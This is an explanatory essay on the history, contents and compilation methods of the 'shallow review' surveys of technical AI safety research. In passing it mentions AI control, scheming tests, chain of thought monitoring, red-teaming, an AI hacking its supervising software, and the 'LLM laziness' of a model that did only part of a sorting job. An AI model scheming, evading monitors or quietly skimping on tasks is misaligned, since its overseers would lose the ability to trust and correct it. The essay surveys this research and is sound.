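# Shallow reviews of technical AI safety research: what they cover, how they are compiled, and how useful they are to newcomers

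## What is a shallow review, and where did the genre come from?

A shallow review is a survey that lists and briefly describes the active lines of research in technical AI safety. Its authors spend an hour or two on each item and say so. It is a kind of landscape survey, a document that sets out who is working on what in a research field. The best-known shallow reviews are a yearly series by Gavin Leech, of the research organisation Arb Research, and a changing group of collaborators. Editions came out in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and a 2026 edition has funding.

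The reviews call themselves "shallow" for two reasons. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) explains that its writers are not specialists in almost any of what they list, and that they spent only about two hours on each entry, meaning the block of text and data on one line of research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) gives the same first reason and puts the time at about an hour. ("technicalities" and "Stag" are forum handles; the first is Leech's.) Both reviews add that they use only public information, so their picture is off by some further amount that the writers cannot estimate.

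An entry in the 2025 edition got about two hours of work. In the comments on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the 2023 edition, one reader recalled writing three opinionated takes on other people's lines of research. Each took something like 100 hours, just to state the disagreement clearly, without resolving it. If that figure is typical, a serious critique needs about fifty times as long as an entry got. A reader can still learn from an entry that a line of work exists, what its proponents hope for and whom to ask about it. Leech and his collaborators mostly don't assess whether the proponents are right. They wrote in the 2024 edition that they do not comment on quality, and their entries link to other people's critiques instead.

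### Some vocabulary

Arb Research define AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. This includes methods for making a model follow instructions or share human values, methods for getting useful work out of an untrusted model, and ways of finding out how dangerous a model is. It excludes policy and deliberate misuse. Leech first meant the 2023 edition to cover only "alignment", which is roughly the task of giving an AI system the aims its makers want it to have. He widened the scope after people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including tests of what models can do.

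The reviews list research agendas, which are lines of work linked by shared methods, aims or people. An agenda often spans several papers and organisations, and one researcher may belong to several agendas. Some are tightly run, and Arb Research give the example of Anthropic's work on circuits, the small sub-networks inside a model that carry out identifiable computations. At the other end they put "iterative alignment", their name for adjusting models by training on their outputs. Teams at most AI companies work on it, but it has no leader. The 2024 edition concedes that an agenda is an odd unit, and that choosing it excludes exploratory work that has no manifesto yet.

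Most entries give a theory of change, the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. Unlearning, for instance, is a set of methods for removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Its theory of change is that if a model learns something dangerous in training, such as how to work with viruses, developers can erase that knowledge far more cheaply than they could retrain the model. Entries also estimate how many people do the work, in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. In the 2025 edition, the estimates are 10 to 50 for unlearning, 3 for a mathematical programme known as the learning-theoretic agenda, and more than 500 for iterative alignment.

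Much of this research is first published or publicly discussed on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and the Alignment Forum, a connected but narrower site for alignment research. The shallow reviews and most of their predecessors also appeared there.

### Larks and the donors

Yearly surveys of AI safety research began with people who wanted to donate money. The pseudonymous writer Larks published the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2016), and *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the annual tradition from that year. A handful of charities were working on AI risk by then, but Larks had not seen anyone try to compare them. Larks planned to assess what each organisation had produced that year against its budget, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health or a securities analyst does for companies.

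Larks acknowledged a limit to the analogy. GiveWell can count years of life and an investor can count profits, but nobody can directly measure how far a paper has lowered the risk from AI. So Larks read the papers and used judgement. One test was how much a paper added to existing understanding. Another was replaceability, or whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written the paper anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that worked on the mathematics of reasoning agents, did very well on the second test because hardly anyone else would have produced such work. Larks found one MIRI paper on logical uncertainty very impressive and admitted to not really following the maths of another.

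Some readers with no money to give still used the reviews. One commented on the 2016 review that it would be useful to people who wanted an overview of the research as well as to donors. Years later another reader, replying to Larks in *Larks's Shortform*, said they had never cared about where to donate. They told beginners to pick a dozen papers that sounded interesting from each annual review, which they thought gave beginners a great overview. Two comments cannot show how most people read the reviews, but they do show that a guide for donors was already also serving as an overview of the research.

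The sixth and last edition covered work from December 2020 to November 2021. By then Larks had so many conflicts of interest that readers were asked to assume one for every organisation in the review. Larks was also spending more time collecting scattered information and less time analysing it, and used the edition to appeal for a research assistant. Larks
 wrote the choice of where to donate in a simple cipher, so that readers could decide for themselves before reading it.

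Larks (2022) announced the end of the series that August in *Larks's Quick takes*. The work took too much time, the conflicts of interest remained, and Larks no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the community. Larks also argued that small donors could probably add little now that large funders had moved in, chiefly Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed three months later. If a small donor gave to a big organisation that those funders supported, the funders would probably give that much less, so the gift would change almost nothing. If the funders had looked at a big organisation and turned it down, a small donor who disagreed with them was probably wrong. That left small organisations that the funders had never heard of, and Larks doubted being able to help with those either.

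This is a good argument against writing a guide for small donors, but it doesn't apply to a survey, because a beginner looking for a dozen papers to read doesn't care who has already funded whom. Two people who replied to Larks saw this. Nuño Sempere observed that there were few in-depth investigations of the whole field. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because so much more was happening in the field, though he expected that they would also take more work.

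### Overviews for people trying to get in

Meanwhile, newcomers had begun writing overviews of the field for one another. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, listed half a dozen earlier ones, including Larks's reviews, with Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) at the top. Nanda had spent a year trying to get into alignment research and had found it hard to work out what was going on. He decided the problem was that newcomers couldn't see the motives behind the work. Researchers who disagree about how AI might go wrong do work as different as decision theory and training language models to summarise text, and a newcomer who sees only the papers cannot tell why anyone would group them together. So he sorted the field into five broad types of approach and explained the thinking behind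 each. When a reader asked how researchers and money were divided among the approaches, Nanda replied that the split was far from even but that he had no precise figures.

Larsen and Lifland came closer to an answer. They saw a clear need for a source on who was doing what in technical alignment, and why, and did not think a good one existed. Larsen wrote most of their overview while he was a trainee on a summer programme for alignment researchers. It opens with a table of 24 organisations, academic groups and projects, listing the problem each works on, its approach and its size. They range from one person's summer project to OpenAI, with about 30 alignment researchers. The table is followed by longer summaries that include the authors' frank opinions. Larsen doubted, for example, that Anthropic's interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) would scale to much more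 capable systems, and he wished the company would publish less of it.

Larsen and Lifland put about 75 hours into the document, or roughly three hours for each row of the table. Measured by time, it was hardly deeper than the self-described shallow reviews. They acknowledged that they knew little of the academic work and that the people they described had not endorsed the descriptions. The main difference from the later series is that they gave verdicts. Larks had also given verdicts, and Nanda had at least offered an interpretation.

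### The series

Leech thought none of this was enough. He opened the 2023 edition by saying that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. He wrote that the existing maps of the field were mostly too old to be a guide, and that there was almost no common knowledge of what people were working on, what they had abandoned and why, or what they had only renamed. When he entered the field five years earlier, people had warned him that it had no settled foundations, and he said the active research agendas had changed completely since then.

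One agenda shows the sort of confusion he meant. In 2022 Larsen and Lifland listed "externalized reasoning oversight", the idea of making a model reason in plain language so that people can check its reasoning, as roughly one person's project for a summer. The 2023 edition lists it as an agenda at Anthropic and names two people. The 2024 edition puts it among the agendas with no public output that year, and the 2025 edition lists a closely related agenda as chain of thought monitoring. A newcomer who found the first name in an old post would have little chance of tracing these changes alone. Organisations change too. Larks's first review covered MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at length. By 2024 the institute and MIRI's mathematical programme were both in the graveyard, the part of a review that lists what is known to be inactive.

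Leech intended the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, to be used as an index. He called it unreadably long and meant people to search it for a word, or to copy it and extract a smaller list of their own. In the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, he advised most readers to read only his editorial and skim the section they work in. He also distinguished the project from "the late Larks reviews" because its main aim was not to direct donations, though he did name a few funds to give to. He signed off until 2028, but the next edition appeared thirteen months later.

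| Edition | Published | Authors | Links | Purposes that the authors gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | November 2023 | Gavin Leech and collaborators | about 200 | A searchable index of who is working on what, and of what became of older ideas |
| 2024 | 29 December 2024 | technicalities (Leech), Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordine and David Mathers | about 300 | Looking things up; orienting new researchers; contacts for policy people; showing funders what already has money |
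| 2025 | 17 December 2025 | Arb Research | about 800 | Looking things up; orienting new researchers; finding people to ask; bringing out broad patterns |

The last column is a poor measure of how fast the field is growing. Arb Research said the number of links rose to 800 because they searched harder and the field had grown, but in the same review they estimate the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become about 360. Nearly all of the remaining increase must come from the search or from looser criteria for inclusion.

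The purposes of the reviews also changed. In 2024 the authors still hoped to show funders quickly what already had money and how much. They found this hard to do, but they included a figure for publicly announced funding in many entries. In 2025 they stopped collating those figures, and the review no longer lists funders and policy people among its intended readers. Both reviews list new researchers.

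## What does a review contain, and what does it leave out?

Arb Research divided the field into about 70 agendas for the 2025 edition, and most of the entries share one layout. The entry "Capability removal: unlearning" is a good example of the layout because nearly every part of it is filled in.

### An entry, field by field

The summary at the top is two sentences long. Unlearning can target abilities and behaviours as well as knowledge. Some methods are black-box and use only the model's inputs and outputs, while others are white-box and work on its internals.

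In the theory of change, a model could unlearn hacking skills, memorised private data and anything it knows about its own safety controls, as well as virology. Developers could also intervene during pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), so that the model never learns the dangerous material even if some of it gets past the data filters. At the end, Arb Research suggest that one could imagine unlearning a tendency to deceive or to seek power. That is much more ambitious than deleting facts about viruses, and the entry does not connect the two.

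The entry then gives some labels, all of them Arb Research's best guesses. The general approach is "cognitive / engineering", so the work involves both understanding a model's algorithms and adjusting its outputs by trial and error. The target case, meaning the assumed difficulty of alignment, is "pessimistic", which is the middle of a three-step scale. The entry also lists three standard problems that unlearning might help with if it worked. One is that a very capable AI could hack the software that supervises it, and a model that had forgotten how to hack would obviously be less of a threat. Another is that humanlike minds and goals are not necessarily safe, though readers have to work out for themselves how unlearning would help with that.

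Sixteen names follow. Three of them, Zesheng Shi, Yucheng Zhou and Jing Li, together wrote one paper in the list of outputs, so being named may show only that someone published on the subject recently. When a reader of the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, wanted more people listed for one group, Leech added them but explained that naming someone was no honour, "just a basic aid to the reader orienting". The outputs are a better guide to whom to write to. For example, Filip Sondej is first author on three of the eight white-box outputs.

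The funders are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, and companies such as Microsoft and Google. Arb Research use Coefficient Giving's old name in some entries and its new name in others, so a newcomer could easily think they are two funders.

A staffing estimate such as 10 to 50 FTEs is enough to distinguish a busy subject from one person's project, but it is too coarse to show growth. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated 9 FTEs for control, the attempt to get useful work out of models that may be working against their developers. The 2025 review estimated 5 to 50, so the staff could have nearly halved or grown more than fivefold.

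The last field lists 18 outputs, which are the papers, posts and tools produced under the agenda. One is a software framework, five are mostly black-box, eight are mostly white-box and four concern pre-training. The critiques field lists one paper, which argues that existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive. But some of the outputs are also critical, and a reader who looked for objections only under "critiques" would miss them. Examples are *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, in which Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues investigate whether unlearning can be reversed, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues.

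A link under "critiques" can lead to anything from a long paper to a passing remark. In the comments on the 2024 edition, a reader asked the reviewers to remove a link to a critique by the researcher Adam Gleave, because Gleave had given no reasons for his doubts and the link diluted the thoughtful critiques around it. The reviewers kept the link and put the reader's complaint in a footnote.

Many entries contain less than the one on unlearning. The 2025 entry on agent foundations, the attempt to put ideas such as agency and abstraction on a mathematical footing, lists eight names and ten outputs but no critiques, funders or staffing estimate. In 2024 the reviewers often wrote "not found" under critiques, so readers knew that someone had looked. In 2025 the line is usually missing, so a newcomer can't tell whether an agenda has no critics or nobody had time to search for them.

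### The companies

This layout works poorly for large companies. Anthropic works on interpretability, control, the character of its models and much else, so its papers are spread across many entries. In the 2023 edition, Leech called such organisations "awkward for a topic taxonomy" and put them in a section for labs with miscellaneous efforts. The 2025 edition has a separate section for them at the front.

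The review profiles OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Each profile covers the company's legal structure, safety teams, investors, critics and any public alignment agenda, and links to its framework for managing the risks of dangerous capabilities. Gaps in these profiles can be informative. Arb Research wrote "None" under OpenAI's public alignment agenda and pointed to the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. It listed no outputs for xAI. It found 13 safety teams at Anthropic and named leaders for most of them, with question marks where it was unsure.

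A table dated November 2025 compares the five companies. The share of staff who work on safety ranges from under 1% to under 5%. The leaders' stated probability of an AI catastrophe ranges from about zero to 25%. Another row gives the dates by which they expect AI to do AI research without people, mostly between 2027 and 2035, and another covers legal obligations under a European code of practice and a Californian law. The last row averages the safety scores that three outside raters (Zach Stein-Perlman, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute) gave each company. The best average is 51% and the worst, which two companies share, is 17%.

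These rows are not equally reliable. The probabilities of catastrophe come from executives' public statements, so a low figure may reflect confidence or just discretion. The averages rank the companies roughly but hide any disagreement among the raters. Readers who care about the ranking should look up the three separate scores.

Arb Research cover seven Chinese companies in one short passage. They write that Chinese companies often don't attempt to make their models safe, then mostly rank those models against Western ones. They list no safety teams, researchers or papers for any of the seven. They mention that academic AI safety research in China is growing, but give a newcomer no way to find it. The passage is the weakest part of the companies section, and its rankings go out of date fastest.

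### The graveyard

The 2025 edition has two short lists near the end. The first names organisations that were still active but had published no technical safety work that Arb Research knew of: Conjecture, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs. The second, called the graveyard, is for what has ended, and lists only half of Meta's research lab FAIR and an agenda called the science of evals.

The graveyard used to be bigger and hold different things. In 2023 it had 17 items, most of them ideas, and Leech often noted what had become of them. Impact measures, which penalise an AI for side effects, had turned into "power aversion". Leech described oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions, as everywhere rather than dead, because nearly every language model now fits the description. By 2024 the graveyard held mainly organisations, teams and people, including 14 researchers under the heading "Old-school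 OpenAI".

Research can continue after a review lists the team behind it as defunct, which readers can easily miss. In 2024 the reviewers listed "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team as defunct. The team had been set up to prepare for AI systems that could do alignment research themselves. Because press reports had described the team as dissolved, a reader asked whether the whole team had gone and not just the name. The reviewers thought another OpenAI team was continuing relevant work, and they and the reader eventually agreed that work on the agenda was continuing without its best-known team.

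Some agendas also disappear without being moved to the graveyard. Question-answer counterfactual intervals, a scheme for getting an AI to work out its own objective, had entries in 2023 and 2024 but is in neither the main list nor the graveyard in 2025. The 2023 graveyard is still the most helpful of the three for a newcomer who has come across an old term and wants to know what became of it.

### The other versions, and the editorial

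Arb Research admit that the 2025 post is too long to read. They also publish the material as a spreadsheet of agendas and papers, a website made by Ozzie Gooen and his organisation QURI, and a public repository with the data and the code that processed it.

On the website's page for evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave), Arb Research reduce each agenda to a name, a one-line summary and a number of papers, which makes the page quick to scan. The numbers range from 3 papers for tests of whether an AI can copy itself to 57 for "various redteams", which means attacking models to see what goes wrong. They are an imperfect measure of activity, because the 57 include at least two works that appear twice and a funder's post about the research it would like to support.

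The reviewers have meanwhile moved their opinions away from the list. In 2023 Leech put a short editorial above it, which included a low-confidence guess that enough people were probably already working on reverse-engineering models. The 2024 editorial opens with a commenter's objection to the whole project, that the review's sheer length fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. The reviewers did not think this was a reason to stop, but they warned readers that the list was "an exercise in quantity" and that activity is not the same as progress.

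In 2025 the editorial grew too long for the post, so Leech published it ten days earlier as a separate essay, *AI in 2025* (2025), which he described as subjective impressions. It covers what AI systems could do that year, how safe they were and what plans people had. The part on capabilities is already mostly of historical interest, but the essay also contains the judgements that the list lacks. In the list, emergent misalignment is one of about 70 agendas. It concerns the finding that a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way may start to misbehave in many others. In the essay, Leech calls the finding that bad traits go together in current models the great safety discovery of the year, and counts it as good news on balance. He also wanted to give a single number for whether the year had made AI safer overall, but wrote that he couldn't.

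Someone who reads only the list won't learn which results Leech thought important. But keeping his opinions separate lets readers who don't share his taste use the list without them.

### Fields that came and went

Nearly every full entry in 2023 has a line reading "Trustworthy command, closure, opsec, common good, alignment mindset", followed by a question mark. These are criteria by which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, would judge an organisation building advanced AI. They cover, roughly, whether its leaders can be trusted, whether it can keep dangerous results to itself, how good its security is, whether it is committed to everyone's benefit and whether its people take the difficulty of alignment seriously. Leech never meant to fill in the line, and said the blanks were there to remind readers how little people in the field often know about one another. The reviewers removed it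 in 2024 because they had made their point and it was clutter.

The reviews made a more serious attempt to report funding. The 2023 entries have a field for resources, which Leech filled with whatever he could find, often the income of an entire organisation. Redwood Research's $5.3 million appears in two entries, one on control and one on anomaly detection. The 2024 reviewers restricted the field to publicly announced funding, but even then their only figure for Anthropic was $4 billion, with a note that nobody knew what fraction went to safety. They could give $55,000 for question-answer counterfactual intervals, but had no figure for iterative alignment, which employed more people than anything else on the list.

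The funding figures were most precise for small, grant-funded projects and least useful for the companies, where much of the work happens. Adding them up would have given a badly distorted picture of the field. Arb Research were probably right to stop collecting them in 2025, though a few remain, including $289,000 in the entry on the values of models.

| Part | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
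| Yudkowsky's criteria | A blank line in most entries | None | None |
| Money | "Resources", often for a whole organisation | Publicly announced funding | Funders' names, with a few leftover sums |
| Approach, target case and problems addressed | None | In most entries | In many entries |
| Large companies | Among labs with miscellaneous efforts | Under "Miscellaneous" | Own section and comparison table |
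| Graveyard | Mostly ideas | Mostly organisations, teams and people | Two items |
| Editorial | In the post | In the post | Separate essay |

### Where the reviews stop

Leech included work in the 2023 edition if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been doing it. He left out governance, advocacy and secret research, and did not look for academics who don't describe their work as alignment. The 2024 reviewers, who summed up their criterion for inclusion as "vibes", made more effort to find academic papers but again omitted policy, activism and technical work in support of governance.

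Arb Research are more explicit about the scope of the 2025 edition. It covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. Besides policy and misuse, it excludes strategy, AI rights, general capability tests, and research on making society more resilient. It also excludes products and practical measures close to policy, such as technical standards and secure data centres.

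In practice, the limits on scope are loose. Misuse is excluded, but one entry covers testing whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the case for unlearning starts from much the same danger. General capability tests are also excluded, but "Capability evals" has 34 outputs, including a study of how much AI helps experienced programmers. In 2023, Leech gave safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) as an example of what he was leaving out, but the 2025 review lists several papers on them under the heading of control. A newcomer who can't find a topic should search the whole document before deciding it is out of scope.

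The limit to public information is stricter. Arb Research concentrate on papers and blog posts, and mostly ignore social media posts, chat servers and private documents that researchers share. They can't see a company's unpublished safety work, or an idea that a small group has discussed for a year but not written up. They say they try to include early-stage work but mostly fail, and end up with legible work, which is work on problems already defined clearly enough to write a paper about.

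Leech has given two reasons for leaving out governance. The first, in the 2023 edition, was that such work gets attention anyway. When a reader pressed him in the comments, he said the post was "already unmanageable" even without policy, governance, political economy and ideology. He asked people not to mistake his choice of scope for indifference.

That is a good reason to limit the review's scope, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be. The reader was asking for coverage of the science of governance and the theory of contracts, where someone with technical skills could contribute, rather than coverage of legislation. They thought that listing only the projects familiar on LessWrong reinforced a bubble. They also pointed to a US National Science Foundation programme that had given 16 academic projects between $250,000 and $800,000 each. Leech looked through it and thought that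 only one of the researchers was doing anything relevant to AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The reader replied that most of the projects looked relevant to them, and that sharply dividing the safety of AGI from the safety and ethics of present systems was controversial.

The later editions partly support the reader's view. In 2024 the reviewers gave the National Science Foundation's programme an entry. In 2025 Arb Research added a large category for work that starts from many interacting agents, and one agenda in it covers aligning markets, cultures and institutions alongside AI systems. The reviewers have therefore changed where they draw the line between technical and social work, and they could change it again.

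The reviews have continued to leave out governance. The 2024 reviewers noted in their editorial that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had just made governance research its top recommendation, a place technical safety had held for four years. A newcomer choosing between the two would find only technical safety work listed in the review.

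## How is a review compiled?

When he asked for funding to update the 2023 edition, Leech (2024) wrote that putting all the links in one place was perhaps half the project's value. Shallow Review's *Methodology* web page describes how his team compiled the 2025 edition. They gathered links all year, skimmed papers, pored over long lists, and drafted a set of agendas from the previous edition, their own knowledge and the papers they had so far. Once they had about 300 links, as many as the 2024 edition contained, they decided to write some simple software to help.

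### Where the links came from

One source was arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. Arb Research says it took every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. (Some academics write "steerability" where others would write "alignment".) But in a list of changes since 2024, it describes searching for the word "alignment" and having to filter out papers about indexing sequences. A search for "AI alignment" would be unlikely to find those papers, so the actual search was probably wider than those three terms.

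Even a wide keyword search misses relevant work, because a paper on how a model works internally may never mention safety or alignment. So the review's compilers also collected every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, is in the review although its title contains none of the search terms, so the author search may well have found it. Together, the two searches work well for finding papers by established researchers and by anyone who uses the field's usual vocabulary, but they are most likely to miss papers by newcomers who describe the same problems in other words.

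Arb Research took every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post filed under "AI", so it needed no search terms for the forums. It added links collected by four other people, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, and went through several conference and workshop pages.

The reviewers also used Twitter, but it is unclear how thoroughly. At the top of the review, Arb Research write that they processed "a year's worth of Twitter", but in the methods they call it "ad hoc Twitter for a year", which sounds more like saving links as they came across them. The second description is more plausible, because Twitter is too large to read in full. So the reviewers covered the two forums completely, searched for academic papers by keyword and author, and found Twitter posts by chance. This makes them much less likely to miss a researcher who posts on LessWrong than one who publishes only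 at conferences.

### From thousands of links to hundreds

The software crawled the sources and collected the links. A language model then extracted the basic details of each item, judged whether it was relevant and suggested an agenda for it. Arb Research gave the model one simple task at a time and say that they watched the results closely. They also tried having a model redraw the categories to fit the papers, but this didn't work well. When a reader asked how much of the review AI had written, Arb Research replied that they had written all of it themselves, though another reader had found invented titles in one entry.

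This automated sorting did not work well enough. Shallow Review's methods page reports that scrapes "miss lots of things" and that the language model's pass also had systematic omissions, though Arb Research don't say what pattern these followed. They mention "LLM laziness", which roughly means that a model given a long, tedious job may do only part of it. They knew of no proper study of this, only that heavy users of these models were familiar with it.

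So people manually checked and reclassified everything that a cautious version of the filter had let through. A cautious filter throws out only what is clearly irrelevant, so it loses fewer good papers but leaves more irrelevant ones for people to remove. The manual check could remove irrelevant papers that the model had kept and move relevant ones that it had put under the wrong agenda. It could not recover good papers that the filter had thrown out, because the people checking never saw them. Those papers could return only if someone on the team already knew of them or an outside reader pointed them out. Arb Research did add many links by hand.

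How much did they throw away? Their own figures differ. They write of more than 2,000 links in the raw scrape, of more than 3,000 that they scraped, and of 3,300 candidate links in the published data. They say in one place that about 700 made it into the review and in another that the review has about 800. The share they kept depends on which figures one uses:

| Candidate links | Share kept if 700 | Share kept if 800 |
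|---|---|---|
| More than 2,000 | Under 35% | Under 40% |
| More than 3,000 | Under 23% | Under 27% |
| 3,300 | 21% | 24% |

The two larger totals are compatible, since 3,300 is more than 3,000. The figure of 2,000 may come from an earlier stage of the scrape or leave out some kinds of link, but Arb Research don't explain it. The gap between 700 and 800 could come from the links they added by hand, or from counting the same work more than once, since a paper can appear under several agendas. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, for example, is in the profile of OpenAI, the entry on tests for scheming and the list of attacks on models.

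The reviewers probably kept between a fifth and a quarter of the links they collected. The share for scraped links is a little lower, because the links added by hand count among those kept but may never have been candidates. The low share doesn't show that the reviewers had high standards, since even lenient reviewers would reject many results from a search that catches papers about indexing sequences. Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

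Arb Research say that their public repository includes all 3,300 candidates. This list is more useful for checking the review than the exact percentages are, because anyone who doubts the filter can look up a paper missing from the review and see whether a person or model rejected it or the search never found it.

The compiled entries appear in a table on the 2025 edition's website, with a row for each agenda and a column for most fields. The row for chain of thought monitoring, for instance, lists 17 papers and 10 to 100 FTEs.

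### Writing the entries and looking for critics

The team divided the roughly 70 agendas among themselves. As they wrote, they split some agendas and merged others, so the final list was quite different from the draft in places.

Two hours is a short time to write one of these entries. The unlearning entry lists 18 outputs, so a writer who spent the full two hours on them, and none on the summary, the staffing estimate or the funders, would have less than seven minutes for each. For the 57 outputs under "various redteams", it would be about two minutes each. That is enough time to read an abstract and decide where a paper belongs, but not to find out whether the paper is right, which is one reason the search for other people's critiques matters so much.

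They found these mostly by working backwards from the research. LessWrong shows which later posts link to a given post, Google Scholar lists the papers that cite a given paper, and Ahrefs, a commercial tool, lists the pages that link to a given web page. The reviewers also searched by hand and looked through the links they already had.

Arb Research found few critiques. They say that technical critiques are somewhat rare and that their coverage of the existing ones is "likely severely lacking". Both explanations are plausible. If a careful critique takes anything like the 100 hours that one reader of the 2023 edition reported, few people will write one. A search that follows links and citations finds only critics who linked to or cited the work, so it may miss somebody who argues that a whole approach is hopeless without mentioning a particular paper. The reviewers also generally left out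 criticism on social networks, where a good deal of informal disagreement between researchers takes place. They did this mostly to limit the scope.

Some entries list only one critique. Debate is a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. The critique in its entry dates from 2022. The entry on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work given enough resources, has only a critique by the agenda's own team at the UK's AI Security Institute. A newcomer should not conclude from this that either approach has survived serious criticism.

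### Who checks the entries

Before publishing, the team asked people to look for mistakes. For most of the agendas they were about to list as inactive or without output, they asked somebody involved what they might have missed. This was sensible, because wrongly reporting that a group had produced nothing could harm it. They also gave a draft of about 80 pages to ten friends who work in AI safety. After editing it, they asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best.

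Arb Research don't say how many of the 50 replied. They thank 34 people by name, "and others", for expert feedback, sources, advice or other help, and some of those 34 may have been among the ten friends. Even if all 50 had replied, some of the researchers would have had to check more than one of the roughly 70 agendas for every entry to get a specialist's attention. A quick review is likely to catch a wrong name or a garbled summary, but less likely to catch a missing paper, because omissions are harder to notice.

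Many of the people best placed to check an entry are also its subjects. Vanessa Kosoy, whom the team thanked in 2024 and 2025, is one of three people named under the learning-theoretic agenda. John Wentworth, whom they thanked in 2025, is the first person named under natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. Neither has any particular reason to ask for a longer list of objections to their own work. This need not make the entries flattering, since some researchers are willing to criticise themselves. In 2023, a group that works on game theory for AI submitted the criticism that its own theory of change was not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI.

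Reviewers sometimes leave the text unchanged when a specialist disagrees with them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes several specialists' remarks as footnotes. In one, Nora Ammann explains that she usually thinks about which states of the world are safe or unsafe, rather than about preferences over future states. Such footnotes take almost no effort to add, and they show newcomers disagreements that a more uniform summary would have hidden.

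### The first two editions

Leech and a collaborator, Stag, compiled the 2023 edition by hand and unpaid. Leech said they had failed to get anyone to pay them afterwards. According to Manifund's *shallow review of ai safety 2024* (2024), his funding request for the next edition, they talked to a couple of dozen researchers to check the descriptions and hear the researchers' views. Unlike the later teams, they also used private correspondence where they could. Leech guessed that the result was a couple of months out of date because he didn't go to parties.

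That method relied heavily on personal contacts, which created conflicts of interest that Leech disclosed. He often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which had two entries in the review. His organisation had received an open-ended grant from Lightspeed, one of the funds he suggested readers support.

The 2024 team started with the 2023 list and set aside every agenda that had produced nothing public that year. To find new agendas, they scraped papers from arXiv and machine-learning conferences, because many researchers never post on the forums. They also scraped every post on the Alignment Forum, but reviewed only the top 100 by novelty and karma (a score based on readers' votes). They then included whatever they judged relevant.

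Filtering posts by karma saved the reviewers a lot of reading, but it also let the forum's readers influence what the reviewers saw. Those readers had presumably voted for ideas and writers they already liked. In 2025 a language model did the first sorting instead. Its omissions are harder to predict than those of a vote, but an unpopular post has a chance of getting past it. Neither method is clearly better. A post could be missing from both editions because nobody voted for it in 2024 and the model skipped it in 2025.

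### What it costs

Leech's funding request for the 2024 edition is the best evidence of what a review costs. He offered donors three versions and said the money was for wages. He gave hours only for the cheapest version, which works out at $100 an hour. The hours below for the other two versions assume the same rate.

| Price | Hours | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 80 | A skim of everything, with the old categories, and corrections from readers in the comments |
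| $13,000 | 130 | Much more checking of details and looking for consensus, and more editorial and synthesis |
| $17,000 | 170 | A section on academics and others outside the usual circle, and a glossy formal report for policy people |

Most of the extra $5,000 for the middle version would have gone on accuracy, and the last $4,000 on covering more kinds of research and serving another kind of reader. Leech also hoped to get more than half of the people covered to approve what the review said about them. The 2024 edition reports only that "some reviewers" were asked to comment on the draft, and it thanks 14 people for doing so. The unpaid 2023 edition thanks 26. These counts are a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked, but they give no sign that the money led to wider checking.

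Neel Nanda, who had written an overview of the field in 2021, brought the total funding up to the $8,000 minimum. He wasn't convinced that much had changed since 2023, but he thought enough had changed to justify an update. He expected the cheap version to have more mistakes than a more expensive one, but thought readers would point out most of them in the comments, and that even a more expensive version would have some.

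Readers found some errors. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, corrected the name of his project, a label for one of the problems it addresses, and its assumed difficulty, which he called "definitely not worst-case". He also said it had two staff for the year and supplied a missing name. Steve Byrnes pointed out that his work on social instincts was in the 2023 edition but not in this one, and the reviewers put it back. This kind of checking takes little effort and is often very good. But it depends on people reading the post and caring enough to reply, so the entries on academics who don't use the forum are checked least.

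The rest of the money came partly by chance. Austin Chen of Manifund, the site where Leech had posted his request, wrote an appeal for several small projects. Matt Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saw the appeal and told Leech that the organisation planned to recommend a $5,000 grant. Leech had raised about $10,000 by then. Putz said the project would have qualified for an existing grants programme, but he largely agreed with Chen that the programme's description had not made this obvious. According to Open Philanthropy's record, the grant was for "capacity building", which here means helping more people to work on global catastrophic risks.

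Another donor then sent $10,000, part of which Leech set aside for the 2025 edition. If none of these sums overlap, he raised a total of about $25,000, well above the price of his most expensive version. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, also funded the 2025 edition, though Arb Research don't give the amount. It also pays for much of the research in the review, so it has an interest in how that research looks. Nothing in the procedure suggests that it influenced the entries.

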